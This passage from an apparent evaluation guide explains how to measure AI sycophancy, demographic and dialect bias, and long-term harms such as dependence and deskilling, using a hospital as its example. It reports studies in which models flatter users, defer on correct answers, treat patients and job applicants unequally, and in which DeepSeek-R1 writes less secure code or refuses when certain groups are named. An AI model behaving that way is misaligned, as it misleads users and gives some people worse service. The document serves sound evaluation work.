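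The test for moral sycophancy avoids the problem by comparing a model's own verdicts. Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 forum posts whose writers were not at fault, had GPT-4o retell each from the wrongdoer's side, and had the models give a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and Llama 3 8B in 68%. Most of these models are now old, but GPT-5.4-mini still cleared both sides in about a quarter of the pairs in Naveed and Fain's experiment. Reasoning may help, as *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, found less moral sycophancy in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

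A model can look better when judged by a single verdict than by its advice. GPT-5 rarely cleared both parties when it had to choose, but in free replies it accepted the framing of both accounts in 81% of pairs. A model that blames everyone would also get a perfect score of zero, so testers should report how often a model blames both sides. A wrongdoer's account may also leave out or soften the fact that made him wrong, so a fair reader who saw only that version might clear him too. Testers could measure how much of the 48% comes from the retelling by giving both versions to human readers.

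A model's sycophancy can also vary with how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models (2026)* adapted ELEPHANT to compare chat products with the programming interfaces that most testers use. The hospital should run its tests through the same interface its patients will use.

### Rates in real conversations

Benchmarks use deliberately difficult prompts, so their rates can't show how often ordinary users encounter the behaviour. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess whether the assistant had been willing to push back, hold its position, keep praise proportionate and speak frankly.

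It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 38% for those about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for roughly 1,100 of some 3,400 sycophantic ones, more than any other subject. Someone choosing a model for a counselling service would not have learned this from the overall rate alone.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, and in 9% of the others. Anthropic thinks the pushback is part of the cause. This is consistent with the tests of changed answers, but people may also push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude does badly for other reasons. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships (21% of them), which also had one of the highest rates of sycophancy.

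Anthropic built training scenarios for its next models from the ways users had pushed back. It then had the new models continue from the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many things change between models.

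The developer produced these figures using one of its own models as the judge, and staff checked only a small number of the judgements by hand. The judge also had only one side of every quarrel, so it could identify an overconfident verdict on an absent partner but couldn't determine whether the verdict was true. Still, few developers have published a rate from ordinary use, and the breakdown by subject is more useful to a buyer than a single score.

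### Effects on people

A high rate of flattery matters more if the flattery changes what people think or do. The best evidence concerns quarrels. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read a scenario, imagined being a person whom Reddit readers had blamed, and saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot over eight rounds. Participants then rated themselves on seven-point scales.

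| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, probably because they already had a view of the matter. Adjusting for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits hardly changed the effects. They also did not depend on whether the chatbot wrote like a person or a machine, which suggests that the content mattered more than the friendly style. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may be how it discouraged apologies. The version in *Science* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, in which people again became less willing to make amends.

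These findings have three limits. Participants said what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. In the second experiment, the researchers had only the participant's account, so some people who declined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Comparing two chatbots also can't show which one influenced people, and if the less flattering one criticised users, that criticism could explain part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* has a better design for separating these effects, because its neutral chatbot neither openly agrees nor openly disagrees and has the same instructions on tone as the flattering one.

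Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and others found in 2025 that conversations with a sycophantic chatbot also made people's political views more extreme and increased their overconfidence. They separated the effects of validating language from those of one-sided facts. According to *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with that study, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot and think well of it, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

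This may explain why opinions changed about equally often with all of Naveed and Fain's personas. A persona that only agrees may offer few new facts. The outcomes also differ, because a person can become more certain of an opinion without changing it. Testers who count compliments will therefore miss the replies most likely to affect beliefs. Those replies may contain no praise, only a selection of true statements that all support the same view.

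In medicine, the evidence is about what models write. Jiang and colleagues cite *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), in which Chen, Gao and others found that models produced more false medical information when they deferred to users. A patient who gets a false answer about his tablets may act on it and be harmed, but the finding doesn't measure how many patients would. Bo and colleagues' experiment on repairing programs comes closer to showing damage to a practical task. An effect measured in one domain, such as quarrels or politics, may not be the same size in another, such as medicine or code.

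### The dispute over what the tests measure

Two sound tests of sycophancy can disagree completely because the word covers so many behaviours. SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least. Ye and colleagues argue that the tests measure different behaviours under one name. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 dealt with models openly giving up or contradicting a correct answer, 12 with open praise of the user's abilities or work, and only one with subtler deference to the user's supposed competence.

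They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Over 94% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but the researchers differed widely on what it was. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that any expert's ratings could replace another's. On average, though, experts counted favouring the user's position as sycophantic whether the model did it openly or through selective framing. When the behaviour concerned the user as a person, they counted open flattery as sycophantic (1.15 on average) but were almost neutral about subtler forms such as a deferential tone (0.14).

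Cheng, Yu and colleagues accept that the behaviours differ and see this as the reason to measure more than one. A version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had tuned for truthfulness was still highly sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Ye and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can adjust a model's internals to increase or decrease agreement and praise separately. A combined score would hide such differences, so evaluators should report each behaviour by name. If a supplier says only that it "tests for sycophancy", readers can't tell which behaviour it tests for. Ye and colleagues find that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat sycophancy mainly as a failure of accuracy, and Anthropic's as a failure of character.

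A more awkward criticism is that the tests may penalise warmth. Someone whose mother has just died doesn't need their assumptions challenged, and "you're right to feel this way" is often true, but ELEPHANT would count it as validation. Cheng, Yu and colleagues respond that they compare models with people, who also comfort each other, and that most of their datasets consist of cases where affirmation is doubtful. But a developer who acts on the score too crudely can make replies worse. When the researchers simply told models to be less validating, the replies lost their supportive language even where it was appropriate.

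Ye and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic. Warmth and sycophancy are still distinct, and a tester can separate them by holding the tone constant and varying only whether the reply agrees, or by checking whether a kind reply still contains the bad news.

Indirectness is the weakest of ELEPHANT's measures because it can count justified uncertainty as evasion. When a model is given one side of a quarrel and answers "it depends on what she would say", the reply may be evasive, or it may reflect a real lack of information. Anthropic's judge looks for roughly the opposite fault, a confident verdict on a one-sided account, so the same cautious reply could count against a model on one test and in its favour on the other. A hospital that wants its assistant to express doubt honestly should not aim for a low indirectness score.

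The tests can also count justified agreement as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues describe one proposal to count only the part of a model's shift that goes beyond what a rational reader of the same evidence would make. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and users suggest the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one about 13% of the time. An assistant is 90% sure of its answer and gives the user's answer a 5% chance. It should multiply its confidence in each answer by how often users would make that suggestion if the answer were correct. This gives 0.90 × 0.13, or about 0.12, for its own answer and 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03, for the user's, so it should keep its answer. If it had been only 60% sure and had given the user's answer a 20% chance, the results would be about 0.08 and 0.12, and it should switch. The method needs a well-calibrated model and an estimate of how often users are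 right, and testers seldom have both.

*From Preference Data to Personalization (2026)* takes a simpler approach. It labels each user claim in advance for whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that the judge can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. The pharmacists could label the hospital's prompts the same way, though they would sometimes disagree about the labels.

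Another objection is that researchers seldom ask users what they experience as flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models (2025)* points out that "sycophancy" implies seeking human approval, yet most of the methods it reviewed don't involve people in the assessment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)* adds that ELEPHANT's categories come from theory, and that nobody had checked whether users perceive them as distinct. Asking users would show which behaviours feel like flattery to them, but not which ones harm them, because people in several of these experiments preferred the flattering replies. If a model gives a wrong answer about a blood thinner, for example, a pharmacist's assessment has to count for more than the patient's.

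## Finding differences in treatment by comparing matched prompts

A pharmacist can judge whether an answer about a blood thinner is correct, but she can't tell from one conversation whether another patient would have received a better one. Suppose two patients send a hospital's AI assistant the same message, signed with different names, saying that one calf is swollen and sore a week after surgery. If the assistant tells the first to see a doctor that day and the second to rest the leg, it may be treating some patients worse because of their names.

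The same harm can appear as harsher judgements of some job applicants or weaker code for some customers. Testers look for it with matched prompts, as they do for sycophancy, but vary the person or the topic instead of the user's opinion. Because developers now report less about bias than they did in 2022, buyers will often have to run the test themselves.

### Building the pairs

The tester first chooses the feature to vary and decides what counts as worse treatment. The hospital might vary patients' names and count the replies that don't tell a patient with a warning sign to see a doctor that day. Making these choices before the test stops anyone from searching the results for a measure that shows a gap.

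Next, the tester writes the messages and makes two versions of each, changing only the chosen feature and any pronouns that have to change with it. Each group needs several names, because the model may react to something peculiar to a single name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of how models summarise résumés, draws from 320 American first names, 40 for each combination of sex and four ethnic groups.

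Everything except the detail being tested has to stay the same, including the model version, standing instructions and settings. Each prompt goes into a new conversation so that the model's first answer can't influence its second. Whoever scores the replies should not know which prompt produced them, so the tester first removes names and other clues and shuffles the replies. This matters for AI judges too, since they may share the bias being tested.

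Finally, the tester sends some of the messages twice, unchanged, to measure how often the answers change by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which six models acting as clinical assistants chose a different action in 2.5% to 23.7% of unchanged reruns.

### Analysing the pairs

Suppose the hospital writes 1,000 messages that each describe a warning sign, and makes two versions of each message, one signed with a name from group A and the other with a name from group B.

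| | Group B's reply fails | Group B's reply is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A's reply fails** | 240 | 60 |
| **Group A's reply is adequate** | 30 | 670 |

The assistant fails group A in 300 cases and group B in 270, a difference of three percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 910 pairs in which both replies failed or both were adequate. If the name made no difference, the other 90 should split about evenly. The test measures how far they depart from that:

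(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

A value this large would arise by chance about twice in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002). The margin of error puts the true difference between roughly one and five points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some messages being harder than others. If the hospital had sent group A's names with one set of 1,000 messages and group B's with a different set, the same failure rates of 30% and 27% would have given a p-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence.

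Random variation can explain many of the 90 pairs with different results, but it should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't easily explain a split of 60 to 30. A study that reports only that 9% of answers changed with the name provides much weaker evidence of unequal treatment, because 9% might also change when the name stays the same.

### Job applications

Economists sent employers matched résumés long before language models existed. In a 2004 American experiment, résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black names. Early audits of language models suggested a similar problem. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites two from 2024. One found racial and gender disparities in résumé screening, and the other found that swapping names changed hiring decisions.

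Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the economists' design with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of candidates for each. The models saw a real job advertisement and a candidate's profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black ones. These are five of the 14:

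| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 points for Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models. There is good evidence that later models don't favour White names in this task, but only one model represents the earlier generation. They also note that favouring either group is unfair. An employer who assumed that any bias must be in the same direction as before would miss Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, which is larger than any of the racial gaps.

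The task was also much simpler than real screening. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% in models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Anti-bias instructions that had worked in simpler tests no longer worked. An employer should therefore test the pairs with its own screening prompt and job advertisements.

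### Medical advice

The largest null result in medicine comes from Young and Matthews' study of pain. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex by stating them or implying them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man on the same case showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Any differences in the models' ratings of pain severity were smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10.

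The result for opioids is less reassuring, because the data from the first part of the study, which covered four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The models also disagreed with one another. The White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, though differences in software and prompt format may explain part of that range. A paired test can show that patients are treated equally, but not that the treatment is right.

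The same researchers had found clear differences in emergency care. For *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), they took 9,346 cases based on real hospital records, changed the patient's sex and first name to make matched pairs, and asked five models to rate the urgency from 1 to 5. The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.34 times as often.

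Nemotron 3 Super changed its rating most often but had almost no overall lean towards either sex. Its changes work out at about 21% of pairs against the woman and 23% against the man, a net gap of under two points. McNemar's test would detect little in a model like this, although sex or name might be affecting many patients in opposite directions. A report therefore needs the net gap, the share of pairs that changed, and the share that change on a rerun. For Gemini 3 Flash, 11.7% of pairs changed, compared with 0.4% of reruns, so most of its changes were not due to chance.

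The same comparison can test a remedy. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex from the cases, Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell to 0.5%, and its agreement with hospital staff's ratings barely fell. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that agreement for all five and increased the changes for four.

Varying features other than race and sex can also reveal differences in treatment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a test in which Omar and others gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient identities. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that bias in three Chinese models varied with the model and the task.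 One of the models, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### Dialect

A model that treats names equally may still treat people differently based on how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers after hearing the same content in two dialects. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives.

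When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's strongest associations were all favourable, including "intelligent" and "ambitious". When dialect was the only cue, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The researchers also ran hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These figures combine the translated pairs with unmatched tweets, so differences in content may contribute to the gaps, although the researchers report consistent results for both.

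Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had filtered and trained against open racism, which is widely recognised, but had not addressed the covert kind. The models they tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all are now old.

Later studies broadly confirm the prejudice but disagree about whether naming the group hides it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate the same tweets in two dialects for 12 traits. All three gave the African American English versions worse ratings, especially for being articulate. The gaps generally grew when a model rated both versions together, as it might when ranking candidates. Naming the dialect didn't remove the bias and often increased it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that naming the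 dialect increased the bias, and that the bias affected the models' decisions as well as their choice of adjectives.

The evidence in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) is weaker than its headline percentages suggest. The study tested ten openly available models with 260 sentences in four kinds of English and measured how strongly the models linked each kind to adjectives relevant to housing. The models linked African American English more to negative words and less to positive ones, but the effects were small, only modestly larger than the differences in how the models described a person who likes red and one who likes blue. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The study measured word probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a landlord's AI assistant would reject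 a tenant.

Neither these three English-language studies nor the next one tested a leading commercial model of 2026. The prejudice has persisted in models released after GPT-4, but its size in the newest assistants is still unknown.

### The quality of answers to different users

The studies above mostly test how a model judges people, but a patient also needs to know whether it will serve her as well as it serves others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Poole-Dayan and others put short biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers when the biography described a user with weak English, little education or a home outside the United States. The models also refused these users more often and were more likely to be condescending.

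Haq and Saldías' own results partly suggest the opposite. They collected over 24,000 responses from two small models on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but refused almost no requests written in African American English or Singapore English. Their answers to the dialect requests were also slightly closer to the reference texts, but more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías represented each dialect with a single invented instruction, one of which began with "Yo", so the finding may not hold for people who really write in these dialects.

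Comparing answers across languages is harder, because translation changes every word. A hospital could have one translator translate its questions into Polish and a second translate them back into English, then discard any whose meaning had changed. Bilingual pharmacists could mark the English and Polish answers against the same list of facts. If the Polish answers omit a warning more often, patients who write in Polish are getting worse advice, whether the cause is prejudice or a shortage of Polish training data.

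### Words and topics that weaken an answer

A single word about the task can have a similar effect. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The test combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the model's instructions, most of which mentioned a type of customer, a place or a group. These details were irrelevant to the code. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times and had an AI judge score the code's security.

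When the instructions included no such details, 19% of the programs had security flaws. This rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong.

CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek did not intend this. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these names with something bad, and that association may then have affected the code it writes.

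The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs. If the baseline also rests on 250, an ordinary test comparing 19% with 27.2% gives a p-value of about 0.03, and about six of 120 comparisons would reach 0.05 by chance. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons. Several of the affected words concern subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive, which is more persuasive than any one figure. The AI judge correctly scored 91% of the 85 programs that a person also scored.

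CrowdStrike also sells security products, so independent confirmation would be valuable. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in an incident database, describes CrowdStrike's own experiment, so it doesn't provide that confirmation. Anyone with enough computing power could run an independent check, since the model is free to download and CrowdStrike lists most of the wordings it used. The best check would use new tasks and find the flaws with standard security tools as well as an AI judge.

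CrowdStrike admits that political triggers were fairly easy to guess. Other triggers may be harder, so testers should start with words that their own users will type and that a developer may have trained the model to treat with care. The hospital could add "I'm in prison", "I take methadone" or "I'm seeking asylum" to questions about a sprained ankle, since none of these details should make the advice worse.

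### How a paired test can mislead

A name can signal class or age as well as ethnicity. If the hospital's names for group A are also more common in poor families, the three-point gap might be a reaction to poverty. The tester can check by mentioning the same occupation in both versions, or by choosing names from richer and poorer families in each group. Young and Matthews cite work by Tonneau and others, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias, sometimes even about its direction. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women as less urgent when only the stated sex changed, but Gemini 3 Flash leaned that way only when the name changed too. A result may therefore hold only for the names tested, so the tester should try at least one other cue before drawing conclusions about a group.

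The form of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the person it is about. Young and Matthews describe a test by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between names was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and switching between rating and ranking applicants had effects as large as changing their names.

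Testing many groups and questions produces false alarms. If there were no real differences, 1,386 comparisons would still yield about 69 with a p below 0.05. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so they needed a p below 0.0036, and the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was no longer statistically significant. The hospital's result would still be significant if names were one of ten features it had tested, but would narrowly miss the threshold if they were one of 40. In that case, the hospital could repeat the test for names alone, with new messages.

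Some differences in treatment are justified. A good assistant will ask a 30-year-old woman with stomach pain whether she may be pregnant. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from *EQUITRIAGE* and left another 22 sex-linked cases out of the pairs. Homelessness is harder to judge. A patient with nowhere to rest may need a longer hospital stay, but describing him as homeless could also lead a model to take his chest pain less seriously. Clinicians should decide which differences each case would justify before anyone sees the results. If the patient with the swollen calf is homeless, they might accept extra advice about shelters but still require the assistant to send him to a doctor that day.

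## Measuring harms that build up over time or across many users

A hospital's AI assistant could pass every test of its individual replies and still do harm over a year. Suppose a lonely patient writes to it every night and always gets a kind, accurate reply. By the two-hundredth night, he may have stopped phoning his brother. Nurses who draft letters with the assistant may slowly get worse at writing them, even though every draft is sound. And if thousands of families ask it for help with a eulogy, each may get a moving text that closely resembles the others.

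Testers can't detect these harms by scoring single responses. Dependence and loss of skill are changes in a person, so testers have to measure the same person more than once and estimate how that person would have changed without the assistant. They can detect narrowing, in which many people come to write and think more alike, only in a large collection of texts.

### Four designs

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
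|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial over weeks | Assign people at random to a system or an alternative, and measure them before and after | Whether the system caused an average change | Weeks may be too short, and averages can hide rare harms |
| Before-and-after study of workers | Compare unaided work before and after a workplace introduces AI | Whether performance changed in a real job | Anything else that changed at the same time could be the cause |
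| Classification of real conversations | Have a model label a huge number of conversations for signs of harm | How common the signs are, and how unevenly they fall among users | The records leave out the rest of the user's life and have no comparison group |
| Simulated long conversations | Have a second model play a user for dozens of turns | How the system behaves late in a conversation, before release | No person takes part, so the effect on people stays unknown |

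Only a randomised trial gives strong evidence of cause, and only for what the researchers assigned. If they randomly assign people to use a chatbot and then compare heavy users with light ones, that comparison is not randomised.

Trials can also miss rare harms. If a chatbot made one user in 100 seriously dependent, a trial that assigned 500 people to use it and 500 to do something else would produce about five cases in the first group and none in the second. That difference falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). At the same rate, five million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be seriously dependent.

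Classifying conversations can reveal rare cases, but because they are rare, many of the flags can be false alarms, as with sepsis alerts. If one conversation in 1,000 shows real dependence, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its flags will be correct. People therefore have to check a sample.

The hospital could run a simulation in which a model plays a recently widowed patient who writes every evening. The tester runs the conversation 200 times, for 60 turns each, and counts how often the assistant mentions other people he could turn to. If it does so in 40% of its first ten replies but only 10% of its last ten, its behaviour has drifted, and a test of opening messages would miss this. However, the simulated widower can't become attached to the assistant and may not write as a real one would.

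### Emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. The 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned them to different ways of using the chatbot, including by voice, and asked about things such as loneliness and contact with other people.

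The assigned conditions made no significant difference. The trial did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so the finding about heavy users is only a correlation. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not have detected dependence that every way of using ChatGPT caused equally.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, in which 183 participants chatted or played every day for 21 days. Chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

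This is only partly reassuring. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The trial also gave a chatbot to people who hadn't necessarily wanted one, while dependence may develop mainly in those who seek one out. Participants with a stronger wish for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. However, this pattern is based on self-reports, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed to each person.

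Averages are less informative if a few people account for most of the emotional use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the cues. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if a minority were seriously harmed, though a cue such as an affectionate message doesn't show whether the chatbot is making that person's life better or worse.

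Together, these studies give little reason to think that using a chatbot for a month makes a typical person dependent on it, but they provide much less evidence about lonely people who use one heavily for a year.

### Loss of skill

Skill is easier to measure than dependence, because researchers can take the tool away and set a test. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 52 programmers, run through a research programme at Anthropic. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

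The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, and was not significantly faster. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, which doesn't match the points.) With 26 people per group, the true gap could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The measured gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to catch an assistant's mistakes.

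Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

The experiment shows that people learned less in one session, but it doesn't show that they lost a skill they already had. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that nobody knows whether such a quiz predicts long-term skill.

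In the experiment's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Warnings reduced this only to about 25%, so Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. A trial that relies on participants to report whether they used AI could easily underestimate its effect, because people in both groups may be using it.

Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI during a study session did better on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained after a week. But students with AI access were also more likely than the others to break the rules of the first test, and excluding rule-breakers cut the gain to as little as 0.15 standard deviations, depending on who was excluded.

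Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials with results in both directions. In a trial of 1,222 people by Liu and others, AI help improved participants' immediate work but left them doing worse without it, and the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial by Barcaui, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. Fan concludes that the effect tends to vary with whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but that no trial has directly assigned participants to one or the other. A developer's usage records can't settle this either, because they show what people produced with the assistant, not what they could do without it.

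Evidence that experienced workers lose skills is much scarcer. In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), on doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Allowing for the margin of error, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

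The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so a real loss of skill in three months would be surprising. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period. The doctors may have been more rushed or tired, or may have changed their habits. The patients differed too, but the second group included more men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often, which makes the fall harder to attribute to the patients. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

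A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
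| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. But the experienced doctors are the better match for those in Poland, and their result is too imprecise to rule out a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had also gained many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss.

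Both findings may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. A hospital that uses AI on some days and not others could still be affected on the days without it. A stronger study would have hospitals introduce the tool on different, randomly chosen dates and compare those using it with those still waiting.

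### Narrowing of what people write and think

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. A common way to measure similarity is to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the similarity over all pairs, though the average means little without a sensible comparison.

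Poems about time have something in common whoever writes them, so measuring how repetitive models are requires a comparison with poems by people. Suppose a similarity score of 1 means identical, and models' poems about time average 0.8 while their answers to unrelated requests average 0.2. If poems about time by different people average 0.7, only 0.1 of the similarity is specific to the models.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the earlier work, which had used unrelated requests as its comparison. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for that. They also re-examined the earlier work's best-known example, in which answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into two clusters. When they labelled what each answer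 compared time to, and analysed the answers in several other ways, the clusters did not hold up. They leave open whether the overall effect is real.

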